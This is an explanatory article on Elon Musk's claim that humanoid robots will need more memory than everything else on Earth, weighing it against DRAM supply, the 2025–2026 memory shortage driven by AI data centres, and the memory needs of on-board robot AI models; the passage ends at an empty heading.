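# Musk's claim that humanoid robots will need more memory than everything else on Earth

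## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

On 26 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, wrote on the social network X that robots' need for computer memory "will exceed everything else on Earth", according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* (2026). He was responding to a forecast made fifteen days earlier by the market research firm Counterpoint Research that humanoid robots would need about twenty times as much memory in 2030 as in 2026. According to 董's *人形机器人存储需求5年增加20倍？*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, an X account named @wallstengine posted the forecast, and Musk replied that the analysis was absurd. A stock market strategist then estimated what mass production of robots could mean for the companies that make memory chips.

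A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and two legs, so that it can work in places built for people. It carries its own computer, which the industry calls its brain. The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026) explains that this computer turns data from cameras, touch sensors and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into movement in real time. The dispute is about the memory in that computer. Musk wrote of robots in general, and Micron, for one, also uses "robot" for warehouse vehicles and simple service machines. Counterpoint's forecast covers only humanoids, so a fair comparison with Musk's claim has to count only humanoids.

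Tesla makes electric cars, but Musk has been turning the company toward humanoids and self-driving vehicles. Fortune (2026) expected this shift to start more slowly than in his earlier timelines. In September 2025, Musk predicted that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would eventually make up 80% of the company's value, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025). This gives him an obvious interest in large forecasts for robots.

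Samsung, of South Korea, is the largest maker of working memory, with 39% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows*. SK Hynix, also South Korean, leads in the memory that sits beside AI chips in data centres. Executives at Micron, their American rival, have made some of the boldest public statements about how much memory a robot will need. Counterpoint Research tracks the markets for phones, chips and memory. Its customers and readers include the companies it tracks, and Micron hosts one of its white papers.

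### DRAM and NAND flash

"Memory" in everyday speech covers two kinds of chip, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the fast working memory that a processor computes from. "RAM", the word in Musk's post, means DRAM here. Each DRAM cell holds a small electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash is used for storage because its cells trap charge behind an insulating layer and keep it for years without power. Flash is much slower than DRAM but costs far less per gigabyte.

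A phone has both DRAM and flash. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra has 12 or 16 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM, according to 박 (2026), in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*, while phones of that class store photos and apps in hundreds of gigabytes of flash. When the owner opens an app, the phone copies the program from flash into DRAM and runs it there. A lightweight laptop works the same way and often has 8 GB of DRAM, like the example in PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*.

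A robot stores its AI model in flash and loads it into DRAM when switched on. The DRAM must also hold recent camera images and the model's intermediate results. If all this does not fit, the computer has to keep fetching pieces of the model from flash, and the robot reacts too slowly to be useful. A robot therefore needs at least as much DRAM as its model takes up. AI also increases the memory that phones need, though on a smaller scale. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Innovation Crucial to Success of Agentic AI Era* (2025) put the baseline for flagship phones at 12 GB and forecast that AI agents would raise the requirement to 32 GB or more.

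Musk's claim is about DRAM, not flash storage. Forecasts often give the two together, so it is easy to count both by mistake. Micron's chief executive, for instance, expects humanoids to need more than 200 GB of memory and terabytes of storage. For a robot with 200 GB of DRAM and 2,000 GB of flash, counting both would give 2,200 GB, eleven times the relevant figure.

### LPDDR and HBM

DRAM comes in several forms. Laptops and ordinary servers mostly use a standard type called DDR. Chipmakers developed a low-power version, LPDDR, for phones and tablets, and it suits anything that runs on a battery. The number in the name marks the generation. LPDDR5X chips are in current products, and Samsung and SK Hynix both exhibited LPDDR6 at the CES trade show in January 2026.

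High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin DRAM chips stacked on top of one another, connected by vertical wires, and mounted right beside the processor. The short distance and the many wires let data flow very fast. HBM is also expensive and hard to make, and it is best suited to AI servers, which have the cooling and mains power to support it.

LPDDR seems a fairly clear choice over HBM for robots, given the limits of a battery and the hardware already on sale. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) describes HBM as unsuitable for use on board and LPDDR5X as the leading option. Jetson Thor, a robot computer from the chip designer Nvidia, has 128 GB of LPDDR5X, according to The Korea Daily. However, 董, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that Micron's management links robot demand to its existing HBM and server products. This is hard to reconcile with The Korea Daily's report that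 Micron has begun sending customers samples of LPDDR6 to win the robot market.

Robots and data centres draw on overlapping supplies of memory. An AI server holds ordinary DDR memory as well as HBM, and TechInsights (2026) argues that designers can no longer treat the DDR as an afterthought. Data centres have also begun to buy LPDDR, because it uses less electricity and gives off less heat. 박 reports that SK Hynix is mass-producing a 192 GB LPDDR module for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, which holds as much memory as twelve of the best-equipped Galaxy phones. Robot makers buying LPDDR therefore now compete with both phone makers and data centres, and "everything else on Earth" has to include all of these kinds of DRAM.

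### Capacity and bandwidth

Capacity is the amount of data that memory can hold, in gigabytes. A laptop that becomes very slow when its owner opens too many browser tabs has run out of capacity. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from memory each second, in gigabytes per second. An AI server is short of bandwidth when its processors sit idle waiting for data.

AI models need a lot of bandwidth because the processor must read most of a model's parameters each time the model produces an output. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and they make up most of the model. Suppose that a robot's model takes up 40 GB and that the robot needs ten new commands a second. If the processor reads the whole model for every command, it needs a bandwidth of 400 GB per second. Doubling the bandwidth could make this robot faster, but doubling the memory capacity from 64 GB to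 128 GB would not.

Bandwidth has also improved more slowly than computing speed, a gap engineers call the "memory wall". The investment bank William Blair estimates that over the past two decades, DRAM bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold every two years and computing speed 3-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 110-fold for bandwidth and 59,000-fold for computing speed.

The distinction matters because Musk himself has said that bandwidth is more likely than capacity to limit a robot's performance. He gave this as a reason why Tesla could put less memory into its next robot chips without much loss. A designer can cut capacity and keep bandwidth, because capacity depends on the number of memory cells, while bandwidth depends on the number and speed of the connections between processor and memory. This doesn't show that the robots will perform as well. 박 points out that Tesla made that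 judgement at the design stage and has no mass-produced robot yet to confirm it. If Musk is right, though, robots could become much more capable without a matching rise in gigabytes, and his prediction about demand depends on gigabytes.

### Bits, bytes and larger units

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Chipmakers and market analysts tend to count in bits, since one DRAM cell stores one bit. Makers of phones, cars and robots count in bytes. A lowercase "b" means bits and an uppercase "B" means bytes, so a terabit (Tb) is an eighth of a terabyte (TB). Each prefix is a thousand times the one before it.

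| Unit | In gigabytes | Enough for this many robots at 100 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| Terabit (Tb) | 125 | 1 |
| Terabyte (TB) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Petabyte (PB) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Exabyte (EB) | 1,000,000,000 | 10 million |

Counterpoint put the memory demand of humanoids at 8,300 terabits in 2026 and 172,000 terabits in 2030. The Korea Daily reported the figures in terabits on the day of publication, and 东方财富网's *人形机器人将成内存未来大客户！研究称五年内规模将增长约20倍* (2026) did so two days later. After Musk's reply, 快科技's *马斯克预判：人形机器人DRAM需求 或超过地球上所有应用* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *人形机器人也要抢内存？* (2026) gave the same numbers in terabytes, which made the forecast eight times too large. The 凤凰网科技 article also dates Musk's post 27 October, a day later than Wallstreetcn's article does.

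Converted to bytes, Counterpoint's figures are about 1 petabyte for 2026 and 21.5 petabytes for 2030. The mistaken versions give 8.3 and 172 petabytes. A reader cannot spot the error from the headline number, because growth is twentyfold in either unit.

### Annual demand and installed stock

Annual demand is the memory that goes into machines built in a year, and memory makers earn their money from these yearly sales. Installed stock is all the memory inside machines in use. For products that last several years, installed stock is much larger than annual demand. In its white paper on AI smartphones, Counterpoint Research forecasts yearly shipments separately from the number of such phones in use, which it expects to pass one billion within a few years.

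On 2 October IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026) described a post by an X user who imagined a world with 10 billion robots, in line with Musk's view that robots will outnumber people. At 200 GB each, they would hold 2,000 exabytes of memory. The user compared this with world DRAM output of about 45 exabytes a year. The robots' total is 44 times larger, but the comparison is between a stock that would take decades to build up and a single year's production.

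Comparing the robots' memory needs with annual output requires knowing how long a robot lasts. If we assume ten years, only for the arithmetic, then keeping 10 billion robots in service means building 1 billion a year. Those would need 200 exabytes of memory annually, a little over four times the output the user cited. That is a tenth of what the original comparison suggests, but Musk would still be right if other uses stayed near their present level. The estimate also assumes that there will be more robots than people.

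### The demand formula

Annual demand follows from a single multiplication:

**annual demand = robots built in the year × memory per robot**

If factories build 1 million robots in a year and each has 100 GB of DRAM, the robots need 100 million gigabytes, or 0.1 exabytes. That is about 1/450 of the 45 exabytes in the X user's post. Demand is proportional to both the number of robots and the memory per robot. Memory per robot is an average across all models, so many cheap machines with little memory can pull it well below the figure for an advanced robot such as Optimus.

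The formula can also help check published numbers, since dividing total memory by memory per robot gives the number of robots. Counterpoint expects the average humanoid of 2026 to have 19 GB, so 8,300 terabits works out to about 55,000 robots for the year. The mistaken terabytes would give about 437,000, so anyone who knows roughly how many humanoids factories make can tell which unit is right.

The formula leaves out the memory in data-centre servers that companies use to train robots' AI models. 권 (2026) reports in *4년 뒤 20배 폭증”…삼전닉스 '로봇 D램' 메모리 새 성장동력 떴다* that newer kinds of model raise the need for memory both in training and on board the robot. Musk's post compared robots with all other uses, and memory is ordinarily sorted by the machine that contains it, so these servers fall under other uses, though one could argue that they should count towards robots because they exist for them.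 Musk named no year, but on this reading his claim comes true in the first year when the number of robots built, times the memory in each, exceeds the DRAM that goes into everything else, including phones, computers, cars and servers.

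## 2025 and 2026: data centres cause a memory shortage

The best public estimate of world DRAM output in 2026 is about 40 exabytes, or 40 billion gigabytes. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) attributes this figure to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited industry experts. No research firm or chipmaker seems to have published the figure of 45 exabytes that circulated on X in October 2026, but it isn't far off. Commercial Times also put capacity growth at 10 to 15% a year, which would bring output to 44 to 46 exabytes in 2027.

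Revenue gives a rough check on the 40 exabytes. DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If they sold a quarter of 40 exabytes in those three months, the average price was about $19 per gigabyte. That is plausible for all DRAM in 2026, since TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest HBM, to cost $24 to $44 per gigabyte in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If the 40-exabyte figure confused bits with bytes, the average would be near $150 or $2.40, depending on the direction of the error.

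Servers take the largest share of DRAM. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a market study for the research firm Gartner, expected them to account for 38% of bits and 45% of revenue in 2026. If this year's world output is 40 exabytes, servers get about 15, leaving 25 for phones, PCs, cars and everything else. Gartner's public summary does not break down the remainder. For phones, the research firms Citrini and Hana estimate that Apple will use 3.0 exabytes of LPDDR in 2027 and Samsung 2.7, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia’s Rubin Set to Outbuy Apple and Samsung in LPDDR in 2027*. Together that is about a seventh of this year's world output.

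Other estimates of the servers' share vary. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Warns DRAM Supply Growth Will Lag Demand Through 2028* cites an SK Hynix analysis in which the share rises from 38% in 2025 to 53% by 2030, which is reasonably consistent with Gartner's number. KB Securities, a Korean broker, estimates that AI operators take roughly 70% of memory shipments. This is hard to reconcile with the other two estimates unless the broker counts only part of the market.

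The 10 to 15% growth rate now looks low. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, a Counterpoint report from September, Hwang (2026) expected DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* describes a compilation of the four largest makers' plans. These would raise the makers' combined capacity from about 2 million wafers (round slices of silicon, each made into hundreds of chips) a month at the end of 2026 to 4.8 million at the end of 2030. That is about 24% a year, though it is a theoretical maximum that ignores faulty chips.

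If output grew in proportion to capacity, it would reach between 59 and 96 exabytes in 2030. It could grow faster than capacity because finer manufacturing puts more bits on each wafer, or slower because a shift towards HBM puts fewer. Robots account for almost none of this expected growth. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), current models of DRAM demand largely leave out humanoids.

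### How AI servers used up the supply

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same production lines (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). But HBM needs far more silicon, because vertical wires take up some of the area of each chip in a stack, and a single bad chip can spoil the stack. William Blair's analysts Naji and Bilbao (2026) estimate in *Total Recall* that HBM takes three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. Commercial Times put it at four times.

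HBM takes three times as many wafers per byte as ordinary DRAM, so a factory that makes 3 exabytes of ordinary DRAM a year would make only 1 exabyte if it switched entirely to HBM. Commercial Times estimated that AI data centres would need 3 exabytes of HBM and other high-speed memory in 2026. This is under 8% of world output, but it would use nearly 20% of manufacturing capacity. The estimate is loose because it includes half an exabyte for saved copies of models in training, which data centres usually keep on flash or disk.

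The chipmakers switched to HBM because it was more profitable. According to Naji and Bilbao, it sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM in January 2026. Its gross margin was 55 to 65%, compared with a historical 25 to 45% for DRAM. SK Hynix was using more than half of its DRAM wafers for HBM. The resulting shortage then drove up the price of ordinary DRAM. TechInsights found that by the second quarter, HBM was selling for nearly the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM but cost about three times as much to make.

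At the same price per bit, a wafer of ordinary DRAM earns roughly three times the revenue of a wafer of HBM, so chipmakers might switch back to ordinary DRAM, which would ease the shortage somewhat. But TechInsights and Counterpoint both expect HBM prices to rise again relative to other DRAM, which would make switching less attractive.

HBM accounts for only part of the demand. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, also need a great deal of ordinary server memory. While a language model works, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it has read or written, so that it does not have to compute them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) gives its size as:

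**KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × conversations × bytes per number**

Layers are the model's successive stages of processing, and heads are parallel units within each layer. In a large model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes. A task of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB, and thirty such tasks running at once need about a terabyte, in addition to the model itself. When this data no longer fits in HBM, the server can move part of it to ordinary DRAM or flash. Tasks are also getting longer. According to Nvidia's data, the average answer has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to 30,000 or 40,000 tokens.

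Agents also run other software, such as search tools and code, on general-purpose processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. Data centres used to install one CPU for every four or eight AI chips. TrendForce expects the ratio to move towards one to one, and each CPU has its own DRAM.

AI companies have kept buying as prices climbed because none of them wants to fall behind, and Yole Group, a market research firm, considers them less sensitive to price than makers of consumer goods and cars. Other buyers have therefore had to do most of the cutting back. Pant expected phones and PCs to use 7% fewer gigabytes in 2026 than they would have without the shortage. The total shortfall is fairly small, at 6.3% of demand according to Pant and 1 to 2% according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

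### Servers start buying LPDDR

The shortage may affect robot makers more because data centres buy LPDDR5X, the memory Jetson Thor uses, as well as HBM and DDR. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system combines AI chips called Rubin, which use HBM, with CPUs called Vera, which use LPDDR5X. The LPDDR5X in these servers comes on SOCAMM2 modules, small boards that a technician can replace, unlike the soldered memory in phones.

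In the original design, each Vera CPU had eight 192 GB memory modules, about 1.5 TB in total. A full rack held more than 50 TB, which the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES compares to the memory of 4,500 premium phones. That is also enough for roughly 400 Jetson Thor computers. Citrini and Hana projected that Rubin systems would use 6.0 exabytes of LPDDR in 2027, slightly more than Apple and Samsung combined.

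Nvidia could not get that much. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), the three big chipmakers had provisionally set aside enough LPDDR to meet about 60% of Nvidia's needs in 2027. Nvidia responded by halving the LPDDR in each Vera Rubin module so that it could build more of them. If the earlier projection of 6.0 exabytes was a fair measure of Nvidia's needs, 60% would be 3.6 exabytes, less than the two phone makers together but more than Apple alone. TrendForce stresses that Nvidia wants as much memory as before, and thinks AI servers could overtake phones as the largest market for LPDDR between 2028 and 2030.

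HBM is also in short supply, and even Nvidia may be designing products around the memory it can get. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that the company was considering stacks of eight chips instead of twelve for its upcoming Rubin Ultra.

Robot makers have much less bargaining power than Nvidia. 박 reports that chipmakers put server memory first because it is more profitable, and that robot, car and phone companies are now asking for long-term supply agreements like those cloud companies had already signed. Tesla has cut the memory in its next robot chips.

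### Revenue and prices

TrendForce repeatedly underestimated the initial rise in contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with chipmakers, usually each quarter. It first forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 8 to 13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised this to 18 to 23%, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. They rose 45 to 50%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. DRAM revenue rose even faster in early 2026, according to Evertiq (2026), an electronics news site.

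| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81.0% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

DRAM revenue grew 3.6-fold in three quarters, and nearly all of the growth came from higher prices. Chipmakers shipped only modestly more bits in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

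Counterpoint estimated that the memory market, including both DRAM and NAND flash, was worth $240 billion in 2025 (Kim, *Memory Market in 2026 Set to Quadruple Compared to 2025*, 2026). In June it forecast that the market would reach $1.09 trillion in 2026 and $1.52 trillion in 2027 (Korea Economic Daily, *Nvidia’s HBM Push Opens Door to $1.52 Trillion Memory Market Next Year*, 2026). Servers' share of that revenue would rise from 37% in 2025 to 56% in 2026 and 57% in 2027. Musk's claim is about the quantity of memory rather than its value, so Gartner's figure of 38% of bits is a better guide to how much memory servers use.

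TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), published in May, gave a lower forecast for 2026 of $889 billion for the memory market, including $619 billion for DRAM. The DRAM figure now looks too low. DRAM sales in the first three quarters came to $444 billion, so the forecast would be right only if revenue fell to about $174 billion in the fourth quarter, while prices are still rising.

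Memory prices are rising more slowly, however. On 1 December TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, or 15 to 20% with HBM included, according to Yicai. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones are struggling to pay more. 蘇 (2026) adds in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone production keeps shrinking, but chipmakers continue to move capacity from phone memory to servers. LPDDR for phones therefore remains scarce.

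TrendForce forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, EconoTimes reported on 18 November. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

Cloud companies may not be able to pay this. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. For every $100 they invest in 2026, they would spend $53 on AI chips, buildings, power and everything else besides memory. In 2027 they would invest $150 but spend only $48 of it on those other things. A company that buys more memory each year but fewer of the chips that use it will presumably cut back on memory at some point. TrendForce has noted that some cloud companies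 are already spending more cash than they bring in.

### When the shortage might end

Memory factories take years to build and equip. TrendForce expects those opening in 2027 to add little supply before the second half of that year and a substantial amount only in 2028. Forecasters mostly disagree about how severe the shortage will become before then, and about whether demand will last until the new supply arrives.

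The chipmakers expect a long shortage. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until about 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung expects it to continue through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron takes a similar view and has already committed most of its 2027 supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). In November, the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, said that the worst would run through mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

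These companies know their order books better than anyone, but they also gain from predictions of scarcity. A customer who fears running out is more willing to sign a multi-year contract, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into such contracts. Order books can also overstate demand. According to Rißka, SK Hynix says that customers are asking for five times what it makes today and that it can at most double output by 2030. But in a shortage, buyers often order the same memory from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need. Hwang sees a risk of such double ordering in servers.

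Counterpoint has changed its view several times. In June it said it could not rule out a sharp fall in prices from the second half of 2027 if a lot of new capacity arrived at once. By September it expected even more capacity, arriving more than six months sooner. But Hwang now thought prices were unlikely to decline gradually for at least a year and a half, because of the long-term agreements. According to GamesBeat, these set a minimum as well as a maximum price, so they can hold prices up after the shortage eases. In November Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

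Other analysts expect relief sooner than the chipmakers do. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell forecast that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029, according to Chiang (2026) in *Sigmaintell*. On 28 November, Morales (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that TrendForce expected prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028. This currently seems the best-supported forecast, since it agrees with both the factory schedule and the slowing price rises of late 2026.

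Some of the new supply will come from CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times what it was a year earlier, and Counterpoint is watching whether it uses the money from its recent stock market listing to expand in HBM and LPDDR6. Rißka reports that CXMT's production capacity is already close to Micron's. So far this hasn't made memory cheap, and shops charge nearly as much for modules with CXMT chips as for others. CXMT sells mainly within China, and its effect on world prices will depend on whether large foreign customers start buying from it.

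Memory shortages have often ended in a glut. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that by the time prices fall, manufacturers have already spent billions on factories and equipment. They also keep moving to finer manufacturing processes during a downturn, so the supply of bits can keep growing without new demand. Cheap memory would help robot makers. But phone and PC makers, who have been short of memory, would also buy more, which would raise the amount robots have to exceed.

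## 2025 and 2026: robots start running large AI models on board

The memory a humanoid needs depends mostly on the AI models it runs. In 2025 companies began to put models with billions of parameters inside the robot itself. That year the American humanoid maker Figure announced *Helix*, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Figure said it was the first such model to run entirely on low-power chips on board.

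The open models that researchers have since tested on robot computers are small compared with those behind chatbots. Most have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and take up roughly 1 to 16 GB. Vorhies, a Micron employee, writes in *The rise of smarter robots and why memory is becoming their superpower* that a typical humanoid has 16 to 128 GB of DRAM. Today's models would therefore fit into the lower part of that range, so a large rise in memory per robot would need another reason.

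### What fills the memory

Parameters, or weights, usually take up the most memory. In the common 16-bit format each one takes 2 bytes, so a billion parameters need 2 GB. GR00T N1.7, a recent version of Nvidia's open model for humanoids, has 3.14 billion parameters, which need 6.3 GB. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) compared the peak memory of several models on Jetson AGX Orin, the predecessor of Jetson Thor. Most of the differences came from the size of the main network and the choice of vision encoder, the part that processes images. The part that outputs movements had almost no effect.

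A running model also has to store intermediate results, including the KV cache that AI servers keep for language models. For a robot that uses only current inputs, this cache is tiny compared with the model's weights. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) analyses π0, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has 18 layers, one KV head and a head dimension of 256, so each token takes up about 18 kilobytes of cache at 2 bytes per number. Images from three cameras make 768 tokens, which take up 14 megabytes (MB), while the weights need more than 5 GB.

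Camera images can take up more memory. An uncompressed 4K colour image is about 25 MB, so keeping the last second of images from six 4K cameras, each taking 30 a second, requires 4.5 GB. Robots rarely need this much, because the models work with much smaller copies. π0.7, a newer Physical Intelligence model, shrinks each image to 448 by 448 pixels, or 0.6 MB. Touch and joint sensors add very little. Five hundred sensors, each taking a thousand 4-byte readings a second, produce 2 MB a second.

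A robot that moves around also needs a map. If it divides a 100-square-metre home with 3-metre ceilings into 2-centimetre cubes and stores 4 bytes for each, the map takes up 150 MB. With 1-centimetre cubes, it would take up 1.2 GB.

The operating system, drivers and other software typically need several gigabytes more, and inefficient software can waste a lot of memory. In Jetson computers, the CPU and the AI processor share DRAM, which may hold a separate copy of the same data for each. *LoopQ* (2026), a benchmark for compressed robot models, warns that memory measurements on Jetson Thor include such copies. In July 2026, Nvidia reported that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots had cut their memory use by up to 15 GB through better software. Fifteen gigabytes is more than twice the size of GR00T N1.7, and the savings let the companies replace a 64 GB computer with a 32 GB one.

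### From separate modules to vision-language-action models

Robots traditionally ran a separate program for each job. One recognised objects, another built a map, and others planned a path and controlled the motors. Each program could be small because its job was narrow, but the robot could handle only the objects and situations its engineers had prepared for. 권 reports that Counterpoint expects memory per robot to rise partly because single models that turn sensor data directly into movement are replacing these separate programs.

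In a vision-language-action model, a vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens. A language model processes these together with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into positions for the joints or hands. Developers usually start from a model already trained on text and images from the internet, which gives the robot some general knowledge. When someone asked a robot running Helix to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. This knowledge requires the robot to store billions of parameters, many of which presumably have little to do with moving an arm.

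Large models are too slow to control a robot's joints directly, so Figure, for example, splits Helix into two models. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and updates a compact description of what the robot should do. The smaller one, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest description to control the upper body 200 times a second. Each model runs on its own low-power processor.

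π0.7 instead plans many movements at once. According to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, it outputs 50 commands at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new set. At 50 commands a second, the model has to run only two or three times a second. Ai and colleagues also trained it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds (ms), so that the arm keeps moving smoothly while the next set is on its way. They tested it on robot arms with fixed or wheeled bases, not on humanoids.

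Nvidia's GR00T models also output movements in sets. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* describes how the first version was trained on videos of people, real and simulated robot movements, and synthetic data, then tested on humanoids from Fourier and 1X. Nvidia has since designed a research humanoid that combines GR00T with a Unitree body and Jetson Thor, according to *NVIDIA builds open Isaac GR00T humanoid reference design for robotics research*.

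| Model | Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes each | Model runs per second | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7.08 billion | 14 GB | 7 to 9 (large part) | 200 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.14 billion | 6.3 GB | up to 22 on Jetson Thor | 20 (simulated arm) |
| π0.7 | about 5 billion | 10 GB | 2 to 3 | 50 |

### World models

A world model predicts how the robot's surroundings will change, often as images. π0.7 can use one to plan. A high-level model first breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". The world model then draws what the cameras should show once the robot has completed the step, and π0.7 outputs movements to reach that state. The robot requests new pictures when the step changes, or after four seconds. The pictures improved the robot's performance in tests with unusual instructions, such as a request for something to eat soup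 with.

This design uses three models with about 24 billion parameters in total. π0.7 and the high-level model, which share an architecture, have about 5 billion each, and the world model is built from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion. If a robot kept all three on board at 2 bytes per parameter, they would take up about 48 GB, nearly five times as much memory as π0.7 alone.

But world models for robots can be smaller. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge has 4 billion parameters and runs on Jetson Thor. FastWAM, an open model with 6 billion parameters that uses a video model to choose movements, also runs on Thor. It takes about half a second to produce 32 commands, which is fast enough for a robot that carries out 20 a second. Judging by these examples, a world model could add about 8 GB to 28 GB to a robot's memory needs at 2 bytes per parameter.

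### How bandwidth limits the size of a model

The LPDDR5X in Jetson Thor has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, according to Nvidia. A model with 7 billion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 7 GB. If the processor reads all the weights on every pass through the model, it can manage at most 273 ÷ 7 = 39 passes a second, however fast it calculates. The limit falls in proportion to the size of the model:

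| Parameters | Passes per second at 2 bytes each | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 46 | 91 | 182 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 39 | 78 |
| 30 billion | 4.6 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 70 billion | does not fit | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Measurements on Jetson Thor come close to this limit in at least one case. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open robot models on the computer. One of these, VLA-0, outputs its movements as 208 tokens and makes a pass through its language model for each. Its 3.75 billion parameters take up 7.5 GB, so reading all of them takes at least 27 ms, and the measured time was about 30 ms per token. The true limit per token is somewhat lower, because the vision encoder doesn't run again for every token.

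At that speed, VLA-0 needs 6.3 seconds to produce eight commands, which is far too slow for most tasks. GR00T N1.7 has nearly as many parameters but ran 53 times faster. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines a whole set of commands together in a few steps. Across the 18 models, the number of repeated steps affected speed much more than the number of parameters, which explained at most 15% of the variation.

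Processing power matters too. Nvidia lists AGX Orin with 64 GB of memory and 204.8 GB per second of bandwidth, so Thor doubled the capacity but increased bandwidth by only a third. Yet π0.5, the predecessor of π0.6 and π0.7, takes 310 ms on Orin and 127 ms on Thor, according to *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). Thor is 2.4 times as fast, a much larger gain than the extra bandwidth could provide. When a model processes images, it reads each weight once and uses it for hundreds of tokens, so fast calculation can help as much as fast memory.

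Still, bandwidth limits how much memory one model can use. Jiang and colleagues consider ten runs a second acceptable for real-time control. At that rate, Jetson Thor can read at most 27 GB per run, about a fifth of its memory. A model that filled all 128 GB could run only twice a second. Adding memory without adding bandwidth therefore doesn't let a robot use a much larger model of the same kind, unless the model runs rarely.

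A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids this because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Nvidia's tests on Jetson Thor, the language model Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters, produced 79 tokens a second across up to eight simultaneous requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is almost as large but uses about 3 billion parameters per token, produced 226. If robot models used the same design, they could fill far more memory at a given bandwidth. This seems to be one of the better arguments for expecting memory per robot to rise a lot.

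### What could raise the need

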